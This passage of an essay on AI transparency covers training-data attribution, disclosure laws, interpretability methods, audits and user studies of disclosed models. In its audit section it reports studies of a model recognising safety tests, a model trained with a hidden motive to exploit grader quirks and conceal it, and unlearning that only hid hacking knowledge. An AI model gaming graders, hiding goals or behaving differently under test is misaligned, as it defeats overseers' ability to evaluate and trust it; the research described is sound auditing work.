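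The method fails under the bank's original rule, which uses the highest income among the defaulters. Giving the record slightly less weight doesn't change which income is highest, so the estimated influence is zero, although removing the record lowers the cutoff by 2. Large models have a more complicated version of this problem. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) used a method that calculates influence exactly and checked the predictions by retraining with the same random starting point and order of data. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the training recipe, because the calculation needs training in which small changes have smooth effects.

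Tests of these methods have had mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, such as that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. It then removed the ten examples with the highest estimated influence for each subject and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated fewer of the false facts, and the drop was larger than when simpler methods chose the examples. This is good evidence that the removed examples helped cause the errors, but a planted falsehood is easier to trace than a fact that thousands of web pages repeat.

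For ordinary training text, *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations didn't explicitly check whether the highest-ranked examples had the property that researchers were looking for. An example may rank highly because of something else it shares with the question, so someone who asks where a model learned a French legal term might get French articles about football. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of examples' influence corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the examples or gave them more weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing the methods. One checks whether they rank known supporting examples first. The other, the only one that measures cause directly, checks whether they predict the outputs of models retrained on random parts of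 the data.

The same paper found that repetition in the data makes the methods less accurate. If two villagers had defaulted on incomes of 14, removing either record would leave the cutoff at 18, so neither would have any influence by this definition, even though together they would determine the cutoff. The web is full of copied and reworded text, so even a perfect calculation of each document's separate effect could miss what a model learned from all the copies together.

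These methods help find documents worth investigating, but proving that the documents mattered still requires retraining the model, which takes the data, the code and a lot of computing power. An ordinary user of an open model could run OLMoTrace, but would have to rely on researchers for the rest.

### The summaries that laws require

Most people who use chatbots use closed ones, and the law requires the developers of these to publish only a summary of their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them.

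Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes what OpenAI published to comply. The disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from other companies, synthetic data (generated by models), and data from users and human labellers. The first category would cover all 15 million sites in C4, including Wikipedia, the voter registers and the market for pirated books. Orr points out that copyright owners can't learn from the disclosure whether OpenAI used their work, and people can't learn whether OpenAI captured their private information. A novelist can't look up her name in it, as she could in Books3. Customers do learn from it that user data can go into training, which is useful.

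Outsiders can't easily check a summary either. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* explains that a model may have memorised a text without ever repeating it to a tester, and that questioning a model can't reveal whether the people in its data gave consent. AB 2013 is also hard to enforce. It gives no agency that job, although the state's attorney general can sue under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money because a company failed to disclose something, which is much harder than showing that the company used their work. A frank disclosure could also give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, so a company that has used doubtful sources may risk less by publishing a vague summary.

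xAI, the maker of Grok, sued California in December 2025 to block the law, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in the complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed, and at the end of October the appeal was still pending.

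California argues in that appeal that the disclosures help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). This seems optimistic, because consumers can't compare models by their data if each company publishes only a few broad categories. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* also notes that most developers train on as much of the web as they can, which leaves little difference between their datasets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues more broadly that people also need this information as citizens, because a few large companies control what anyone knows about how the systems work.

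The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Large developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. For a dataset like C4, that would be about 1.5 million sites. The list would include Willison's blog and the white supremacist site Stormfront, which ranked 27,505th in C4, but not the message board 4chan, which ranked 4,339,889th.

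The duty to publish took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. These can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a large company has far more reason to comply than under California's law. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* accuses the largest developers of avoiding the requirement. Fines can make a company complete the template, but the Commission may need to see the data to find out whether the answers are true.

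### Why the data were included

Orr, who studies how people create datasets, thinks that even much more detailed disclosures would leave out the most important part. He argues that decisions about how to collect, filter and label data determine what goes into a dataset, whose data a model learns from and who suffers if something goes wrong. A list of contents shows the result of these decisions but not the reasons for them. Documentation that developers write afterwards makes a messy process look orderly, so readers may not realise that other choices were possible.

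His evidence comes partly from earlier research on the people who make datasets, including *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), which draws on interviews with 18 of them. (Crawford also co-wrote *Seeing without knowing*.) He gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own, and outsiders don't know how these choose which pages to visit. Research on other crawlers has found that they can favour older, well-linked sites in English that belong to institutions.

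Supporters of disclosure can reply that outsiders need to know what is in a dataset before they can ask why it is there. The Open Markets Institute, which joined a brief in defence of AB 2013, says that basic disclosures can help people notice possible copyright problems and bias. The text of the 190,000 books in Books3, for example, doesn't explain why they were put together, but once Reisner knew what they were, he telephoned Shawn Presser, the programmer who had collected them. Presser said he had feared that only wealthy companies would be able to build such models, and wanted to give independent developers training data as good as OpenAI's. The Post similarly asked Common Crawl, the non-profit whose scrape Google had filtered, how it chose pages. Common Crawl answered that it tried to prioritise the most important and reputable sites, and didn't try to avoid copyrighted ones.

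Companies don't always answer questions about their training data, and Meta declined to comment on its use of Books3. But people can object to the use of their work without knowing the reason for it, and Bloomberg told Reisner that it would leave Books3 out of future versions of its model. People can do more with a list of a dataset's contents than Orr thinks, though he is right that the list doesn't explain a model's origins.

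The reply works much better for a list of sources than for the summaries companies now publish, because a phrase like "publicly available internet sources" doesn't identify anyone a journalist could contact. Laws can also require developers to give reasons directly. AB 2013 already requires them to state what purpose each source serves, though they can answer that as vaguely as everything else.

Published filtering methods can partly explain what a dataset contains and lacks, without anyone having to guess at its makers' motives. Google filtered C4 with a public list of 402 English terms and one emoji, and researchers showed that such a list also removes some non-sexual writing about LGBTQ people. The final dataset alone wouldn't show this, because it doesn't contain the removed pages. Thiel could likewise explain why LAION's filter had missed so much. It searched for concepts such as "underaged",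 a legal category that an image model doesn't really recognise, although a child-protection organisation could have supplied fingerprints of known images.

### Privacy and copyright

Publishing training data can harm the people in it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, which LAION had taken from the web without their knowledge. Because the dataset was open, the organisation could find the photos and have LAION remove links to them, but everyone else had access to the links too. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could also make personal information in training data easier to find.

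Even correcting a public dataset can be dangerous. Thiel realised that if LAION deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could find those links by comparing the old and new versions. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, to make the illegal ones hard to pick out.

Grant and Wischik (2020) argue in *Show Us the Data* that privacy and explanation conflict in principle. People who distrust an explanation of a system's decision will want to see the data the system learned from. In court, they will demand the real records, because anonymised ones might hide the problem. At the village bank, the applicant earning 17 could prove that she was refused a loan because of one past default only by seeing the record of a neighbour who earned 14. In a village, removing the neighbour's name might not hide their identity.

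Grant and Wischik go too far when they conclude that people can have privacy or an explanation but not both. The cutoff of 18 already explains what the bank did with her application, and she needs the records only to find out why the cutoff is 18. Their argument is convincing about a model's origins, and it is a good reason not to publish medical or financial records, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the names of the websites a chatbot learned from.

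Copyright is a reason not to publish the text, because posting a dataset of books gives away copies of them. LAION distributed links instead of images partly for this reason, and as a result nearly a third of the evidence was gone by the time Thiel looked. But a list of titles doesn't replace the books, and their authors are often the people who most want to see the list. Companies also keep such lists private to protect themselves from copyright owners, which doesn't help the owners. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that developers commonly cite the threat of lawsuits to explain why they share less about their data.

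The Atlantic has since added other kinds of work to its search tools. *Artists can now check whether their tracks appear in AI training datasets* (Kircelli, 2026) reports that musicians can search for their tracks in four datasets that hold millions of recordings. The Atlantic's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025), which provides a search tool for videos, warns that a company may have left out part of a dataset when it trained its model. A musician who finds her song in one of the music datasets therefore still needs the company to say whether it used the song.

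## Model weights: what can be learned from them

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download published weights, run the model and check what it does without relying on the company's account. But a person could not read through all the weights. A language model with seven billion weights is fairly small today, and reading one weight per second, day and night, would take about 222 years.

The reader would have learned very little by then, because a single weight means nothing alone. Suppose a tiny piece of a network multiplies its input x by one weight, w, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second weight, v:

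output = v × max(0, w × x)

Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight, w, and then by another, v. If w is 2 and v is 3, an input of 1 gives 6. If w is 20 and v is 0.3, an input of 1 also gives 6, and the two versions agree on every other input as well. Someone who saw only that w had risen from 2 to 20 might wrongly think the input now counted for ten times as much. In a large network, the effect of each weight depends in this way on many others.

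Researchers therefore spend little time reading weights. They use the weights to run the model and then study its *activations*, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing a particular text. Activations change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. A chatbot's website doesn't show the weights or the activations. Someone who has the weights can record the activations, repeat a test under the same conditions, and change one word of the input to see how the activations change. They can also overwrite some activations or delete some weights and see what the model writes.

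### Probes, features and circuits

The simplest way to study activations is with a *probe*, a small program that researchers train to read one fact from them. To find out whether a model registers that a text is in French, they might run the model on a thousand French sentences and a thousand English ones, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that fact. Researchers have to think of the question before they train a probe, and the answer is usually a number or a single word. *LatentQA* tries to overcome these limits by training a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

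In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues probed a small language model that they had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Yet their best probe could classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, or roughly one square per board. When the network had random weights, the error rate was about 25%.

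Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so the Othello model might have contained the position without using it. Li and colleagues tested this by altering the activations until they matched a different board. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board, so it was using the position. The probes explained that part of its behaviour, but not how the network worked out the position from the moves.

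Researchers using *feature extraction* don't need a question in advance. They look for recurring patterns in the activations and then work out what each pattern responds to. Looking at individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, is often not enough, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

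Suppose a model represents three concepts with two neurons. French text produces the activations (1, 0), legal text produces (0, 1), and football text produces (1, 1). If the activations are (1, 1), the text could be about football, or it could be a legal text in French. Extraction methods train a second model to describe the activations accurately with as few features as possible. The second model would describe (1, 1) as "football", which takes one feature instead of two. This is usually a sensible guess, since most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model can represent, but it would be wrong for a French contract.

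Ameisen and colleagues extracted up to 10 million features from an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They rebuilt the 18-layer model with features in place of its neurons. In half of the test cases, the rebuilt model's top choice for the next token matched the original's. The team excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher or lower. The rebuilt model kept the original's attention layers, which move information between tokens, so the features replaced only part of the network.

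*Circuit tracing* links features into an account of how a model produced one word. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the made-up acronym with "DAG". They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the feature's strength by the strength of the connection. For example, if the feature for "Digital" had a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature, it would contribute 2. The resulting diagram has three main paths, which start at the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to a feature for writing that word's first letter, and then to a feature for writing "DAG".

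The team checks such diagrams by strengthening or weakening a feature inside the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as predicted. They generally do, with some deviations. But the diagram explains only part of how the model produced one word of one answer. A diagram for even a short text can have millions of connections. The standard way of trimming it removes about nine-tenths of its points and a fifth of the behaviour it explains, and often leaves tens of thousands of connections. The method also can't show why the model's attention went to certain words. The word "National" barely appears in the diagram, and the team suspects that it affects the answer mainly through attention.

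A circuit found for one sentence may not apply to the next. To complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model has to supply "Mary". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how three language models did this and found that the circuit changed with the structure of the sentence. The changes were systematic, so it may be possible to describe them all, but this task is one of the simplest that a language model performs.

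### How much of a network anyone can explain

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, feature extraction and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many spots that some passed by chance. The Othello study guarded against such false findings by probing a random network for comparison, and an explanation without this check deserves much less trust.

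Researchers also disagree about how tangled real networks are. A 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since become far more optimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of the neuron units in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some independent support. In its tests, single neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

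Both pieces of work depended on open weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a blogger who writes as testingthewaters praises Goodfire's results but points out that outsiders don't know whether they apply to the leading companies' closed models. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how billions of weights combine to produce an answer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want an explanation detailed enough to be accurate and short enough for a person to grasp, and that no such explanation may exist for a terabyte-sized model. That is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but a partial one can still be useful.

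Two of the best-known teams have largely stopped seeking a complete understanding of networks, at least for now. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text, however, is proving tractable.

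Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how such a translator works:

1. Researchers record a model's activations at one layer as it processes one token.
2. A copy of the model turns these numbers into a written description.
3. A second copy sees only the description and tries to recreate the numbers.
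4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the recreated numbers closer to the originals.

Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so, as Anthropic explains in its summary of the work, the team can't check a description directly. It counts a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it:

share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

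The finished translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score covers only the numbers at one layer, so it doesn't mean that the translators explained 60% to 80% of the model's behaviour.

A rhyming test gives a better idea of how useful the descriptions are. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, which is good evidence that the model had prepared its rhyme in advance. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

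The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specific claims, and trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

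In one case the translator helped explain the origin of a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translator's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led the team to guess that somebody had translated training questions into English but left the answers as they were, and a search of the training data found such examples. A person who had downloaded only the model's weights couldn't have confirmed the guess, because that required the training data.

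### What a chat window can't show

Most people who test a commercial model can only send it questions and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish this from three other kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What the tester gets | A test it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Asking one question in many different ways |
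| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each next word | Using those probabilities to guide a search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Retraining it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to a dataset |

Publishing weights gives everyone white-box access, though it provides none of the material in the last row.

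Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss too much. Testers can't try every input, so they can easily miss a fault that only a particular phrase triggers. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. Black-box testers also can't separate the model's behaviour from the effects of any filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the fault. Testing with the weights doesn't require publishing them, since a developer could give an auditor the same access privately.

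*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. A system's outputs show how it behaves in practice, and the same kind of test works on systems of any design. This is an important advantage because explanations of activations can easily mislead. But the paper leaves open when auditors need more than this, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

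Later evidence mostly supports the case for examining a model's internals. Shone and Dunlap studied models that developers had retrained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Such a model scores worse on questions about the subject, so a tester who sees only its answers might conclude that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap found signs in the neurons that most of the unlearning methods had only hidden it.

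Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a safety test as a test, which matters because a model that does so may behave differently in ordinary use. They translated activations from 50 random tokens in each answer. The translations showed such signs in more than 5% of answers on 10 of the 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those 10 the model's own writing showed none. In a comparison group of real coding sessions, the rate was 4%, or two sessions, both of which were about designing tests. On one of the 16 sets, reading the model's written reasoning caught more cases than translating its activations, because the relevant remarks took up only a small part of very long answers.

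The same team had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford paper on 52 quirks of the software that grades chatbots' answers, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model had learned to exploit 47 of these quirks and to hide this. Agents with the translator could discover the motive without seeing any training data. Extracted features didn't help, because they revealed things like the chocolate but not the motive. Agents that had neither tool and could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, also did well because they found the invented paper almost immediately. White-box access can partly make up for missing data, but when the data are available, a simple search may work as well.

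### Political censorship in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. People soon noticed that the model avoided subjects such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Outsiders could measure much of this just by asking it questions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) submitted 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply, but in 11.1% of the valid replies, keywords about the topic appeared in the reasoning that DeepSeek shows before it answers and not in the answer.

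*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of them. Because the prompts were chosen for R1's tendency to censor them, V3 would censor fewer of them even if the two models were equally restrictive overall. But the difference is very large, which suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's later training.

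Someone using DeepSeek's own service can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter the company runs around them. *R1dacted* avoids this problem by studying "local" censorship, meaning refusals built into the model. Anyone with the weights can run R1 on their own computers without the company's filters, so any refusals that remain must come from the model.

People who have a model's weights can also try to change the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two kinds of work on R1 that nobody could have done through a chat window. Some groups retrained it on factual answers to questions it had refused. Others looked for the weights most closely associated with censorship and altered or removed them. Both approaches produced models that refused far less often and reasoned about as well as before.

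Removing weights gives better evidence of what R1 contained than retraining does. If a retrained model describes the events of 1989 correctly, the facts may have been in the original weights or may have come from the new examples. Removing weights adds no facts, so a model that can answer afterwards probably had the information already. *Six misconceptions about large language models* concludes that the censorship was neither a superficial layer over a neutral model nor essential to it. It adds that outsiders can't tell how much of a closed model's behavior comes from its weights and how much from an external filter.

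The experiments give a fairly good understanding of one part of R1's behaviour, and some understanding of its mechanism. They don't reveal who at DeepSeek decided what the model should avoid, or what instructions they had.

### Rules short enough to read

The claim that weights are unreadable is true of large networks, but it isn't true of every learned model. Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes includes a rule for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. A computer chose its points from data:

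| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| An earlier arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 on release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over on release | −1 |

The total gives the risk:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − total))

A 24-year-old with three earlier arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. With the same record, the risk would fall to 50% at 25, when the score drops to 1, and would be 26.9% at 40. The model's weights are the five integers, plus one more constant in the formula, so publishing them reveals the whole rule. There are at most 18 possible combinations of age and record for an adult, and a defence lawyer could list the risk for each on one sheet of paper. The lawyer could also ask why turning 25 should lower a client's risk by 23 percentage points.

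Rudin argues that it is better to use readable models from the start, provided they are accurate enough, than to explain a complicated model with a simpler one. The simple model must sometimes disagree with the original, since otherwise nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and none of those people can tell that the explanation doesn't apply to them.

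Rudin gives two reasons to expect that an accurate model can often be simple enough to read. On data such as age and number of arrests, complicated models usually predict little better than simple ones. And for many problems, a large number of different models fit the data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. This makes it worth looking for a readable model, but doesn't guarantee finding one. Someone has to search and compare the results each time, and a company that sells a secret formula has little incentive to do so.

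The short rule is readable partly because it has few weights and partly because each weight applies to something with a name, as the −1 applies to people aged 40 or over. In a language model, most weights connect one unnamed number to another, and researchers have to work out what those numbers represent before they can say what a weight does. Feature extraction attempts to identify what they represent. A five-line rule doesn't need this step, so a law requiring the publication of weights would reveal far more about a court's risk score of this kind than about a chatbot.

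### Learning by experiment

Ananny and Crawford argue that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them, which is a reason to publish weights. A person who has a model can test an idea about it by changing something and seeing what happens, as the groups that removed R1's censorship did. Journalists did something similar with the model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation. People using a chat window can also experiment, but they can change only the inputs.

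Open weights also let outsiders check methods that companies developed on closed models. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so nobody else can repeat its work on Claude. But it has released free software that traces circuits in popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology because in both fields people study mechanisms that nobody designed.

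Some of these experiments no longer require a powerful computer. The website Neuronpedia lets visitors explore circuit diagrams and read translated activations from several open models in a browser. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) added a demonstration of which concepts a Qwen model represents at its middle layers. Without such a site, experimenting on the largest models is expensive. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop.

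Tools like these resemble the simplified construction kits that Ananny and Crawford describe, but their feature labels can be wrong. A person, or more often another language model, chooses each label, and a visitor who accepts a wrong one will misunderstand the experiment. Specialists can test a label by altering the activations. Experiments with lay readers are needed to show how they interpret the labels.

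People who can alter a model can also remove its safeguards and use it to do harm. But for research on behaviour and mechanism, the weights are the most useful thing a developer could publish, because researchers can change the finished model and observe effects that they could only infer from the training code.

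## What ordinary readers make of disclosed models

Most people affected by a model will never study its activations. They are more likely to see a formula, a chart or a page of plain language. Experiments can test whether such a disclosure helps readers predict what the model does, makes them trust it more, or helps them notice its mistakes. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a disclosure can produce one without the others.

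### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured these effects separately in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help.

The model was a simple formula for predicting apartment prices. One version started with a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another also used six more facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The two versions almost always predicted the same price, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the model looked to them.

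In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. Mei and colleagues warn that too much information can overwhelm readers, and eight numbers seem to have been enough to do so here.

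Being able to predict the model didn't make people use it better. The model was more accurate than the participants, so copying its prices would have improved their results on average. But people shown the two-fact formula strayed from those prices about as much as people with the hidden eight-fact one. Those shown the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't clearly recur in the second experiment.

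The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price, almost as much as its entire floor area did. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't, so seeing it made them worse at correcting the mistake. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth.

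The other two experiments suggest that the formula's numbers probably distracted people from what was odd about the apartment. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula were no worse at correcting the model than those who did not. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to them, but it again made people who saw no warning worse at correcting the model.

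The researchers had designed the test by reading the same formula. They saw that it would greatly overprice extra bathrooms, so they invented an apartment to exploit this. They were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to price apartments for a payment of $2.50. The experiments are therefore a good argument against showing a model's workings to someone who is busy making a decision, but a much weaker one against publishing them for people who want to look for faults.

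### Reading a model and trying it out

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared showing people a model's workings with letting them experiment with it. The 199 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, studied an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

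Some participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the decision, and others saw only the decisions. In each group, some could change an applicant's details and see the result, while the rest could only browse fixed examples. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered.

Everyone then took a twelve-question quiz. One question asked whether an applicant would gain more from a higher verbal score or a higher quantitative score on the entrance test. A few questions were about facts whose names the researchers had hidden, so nobody could answer them from general knowledge about universities. The table gives average results, with felt understanding and trust on seven-point scales.

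| What people had | Correct answers out of 12 | Felt understanding | Trust | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples with workings | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable examples | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable examples with workings | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

Seeing the workings added about one correct answer, and being able to change the inputs added about two. The small gain from fixed examples alone could easily be due to chance, although Cheng and colleagues describe it in the text as an improvement. These results support Ananny and Crawford's view that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them. They also suggest that ordinary readers would gain more from a published model they can try out than from one they can only read. Cheng and colleagues mention the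 time people spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz, so part of the gain may come from trying out the questions on the model, which anyone with a working copy could also do.

The best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, even though the model was linear and had only fifteen inputs. People with a university degree scored about one point higher than those without one, but the experiment produced no evidence that the interfaces helped them more.

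People who saw the algorithm's workings scored higher on the quiz but didn't feel they understood it better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have made them more aware of how complicated it was. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants explained that they didn't want a machine to make the final decision, or that they wanted to argue their case to a person, and showing them how the algorithm works doesn't address either objection.

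### Trust and the feeling of understanding

Governments often hope that transparency will make citizens trust them, and several experiments have measured trust rather than understanding. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested separately how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affected trust. Participants considered either a rejected visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had a stronger effect than access, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human official involved. The effects differed between the two cases.

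*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. FORRT's catalogue of replications classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanation again raised trust, but this time access to the algorithm also affected trust. Publishing an algorithm may therefore reassure people in some places, whether or not they understand it.

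People can come to trust a system more without understanding it better. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two representative surveys, of 717 and 1,005 people, that tested a mock version of a system used by the Dutch police. The first compared an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, and both together. Each of these raised trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a government could gain trust even if its explanation taught citizens almost nothing.

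People can also feel that they understand a system when they have learned only what it is for. Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, collected 55 short descriptions of language software for the public, such as news readers and translation tools. Four doctoral students separately rated how well each description explained the system's task and how it worked. Ten online workers then read each description and said how well they felt they understood it.

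The clearer the task was, the more readers felt that they understood both the task (a correlation of 0.49) and how the system worked (0.40). Better descriptions of how the system worked were not significantly related to either feeling. According to Saxon and colleagues, the link between a clear task and a sense of knowing how the system works is illusory, since describing the problem of translating French into Arabic, for example, does not explain how the software does it.

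This was a pilot study, and its correlations don't prove that clear descriptions of the task caused the feeling. The descriptions were summaries of academic papers, which their authors hadn't written for the public. The students agreed less about how well a description explained the system's workings than about how well it explained the task, and inconsistent ratings make a real relationship harder to find.

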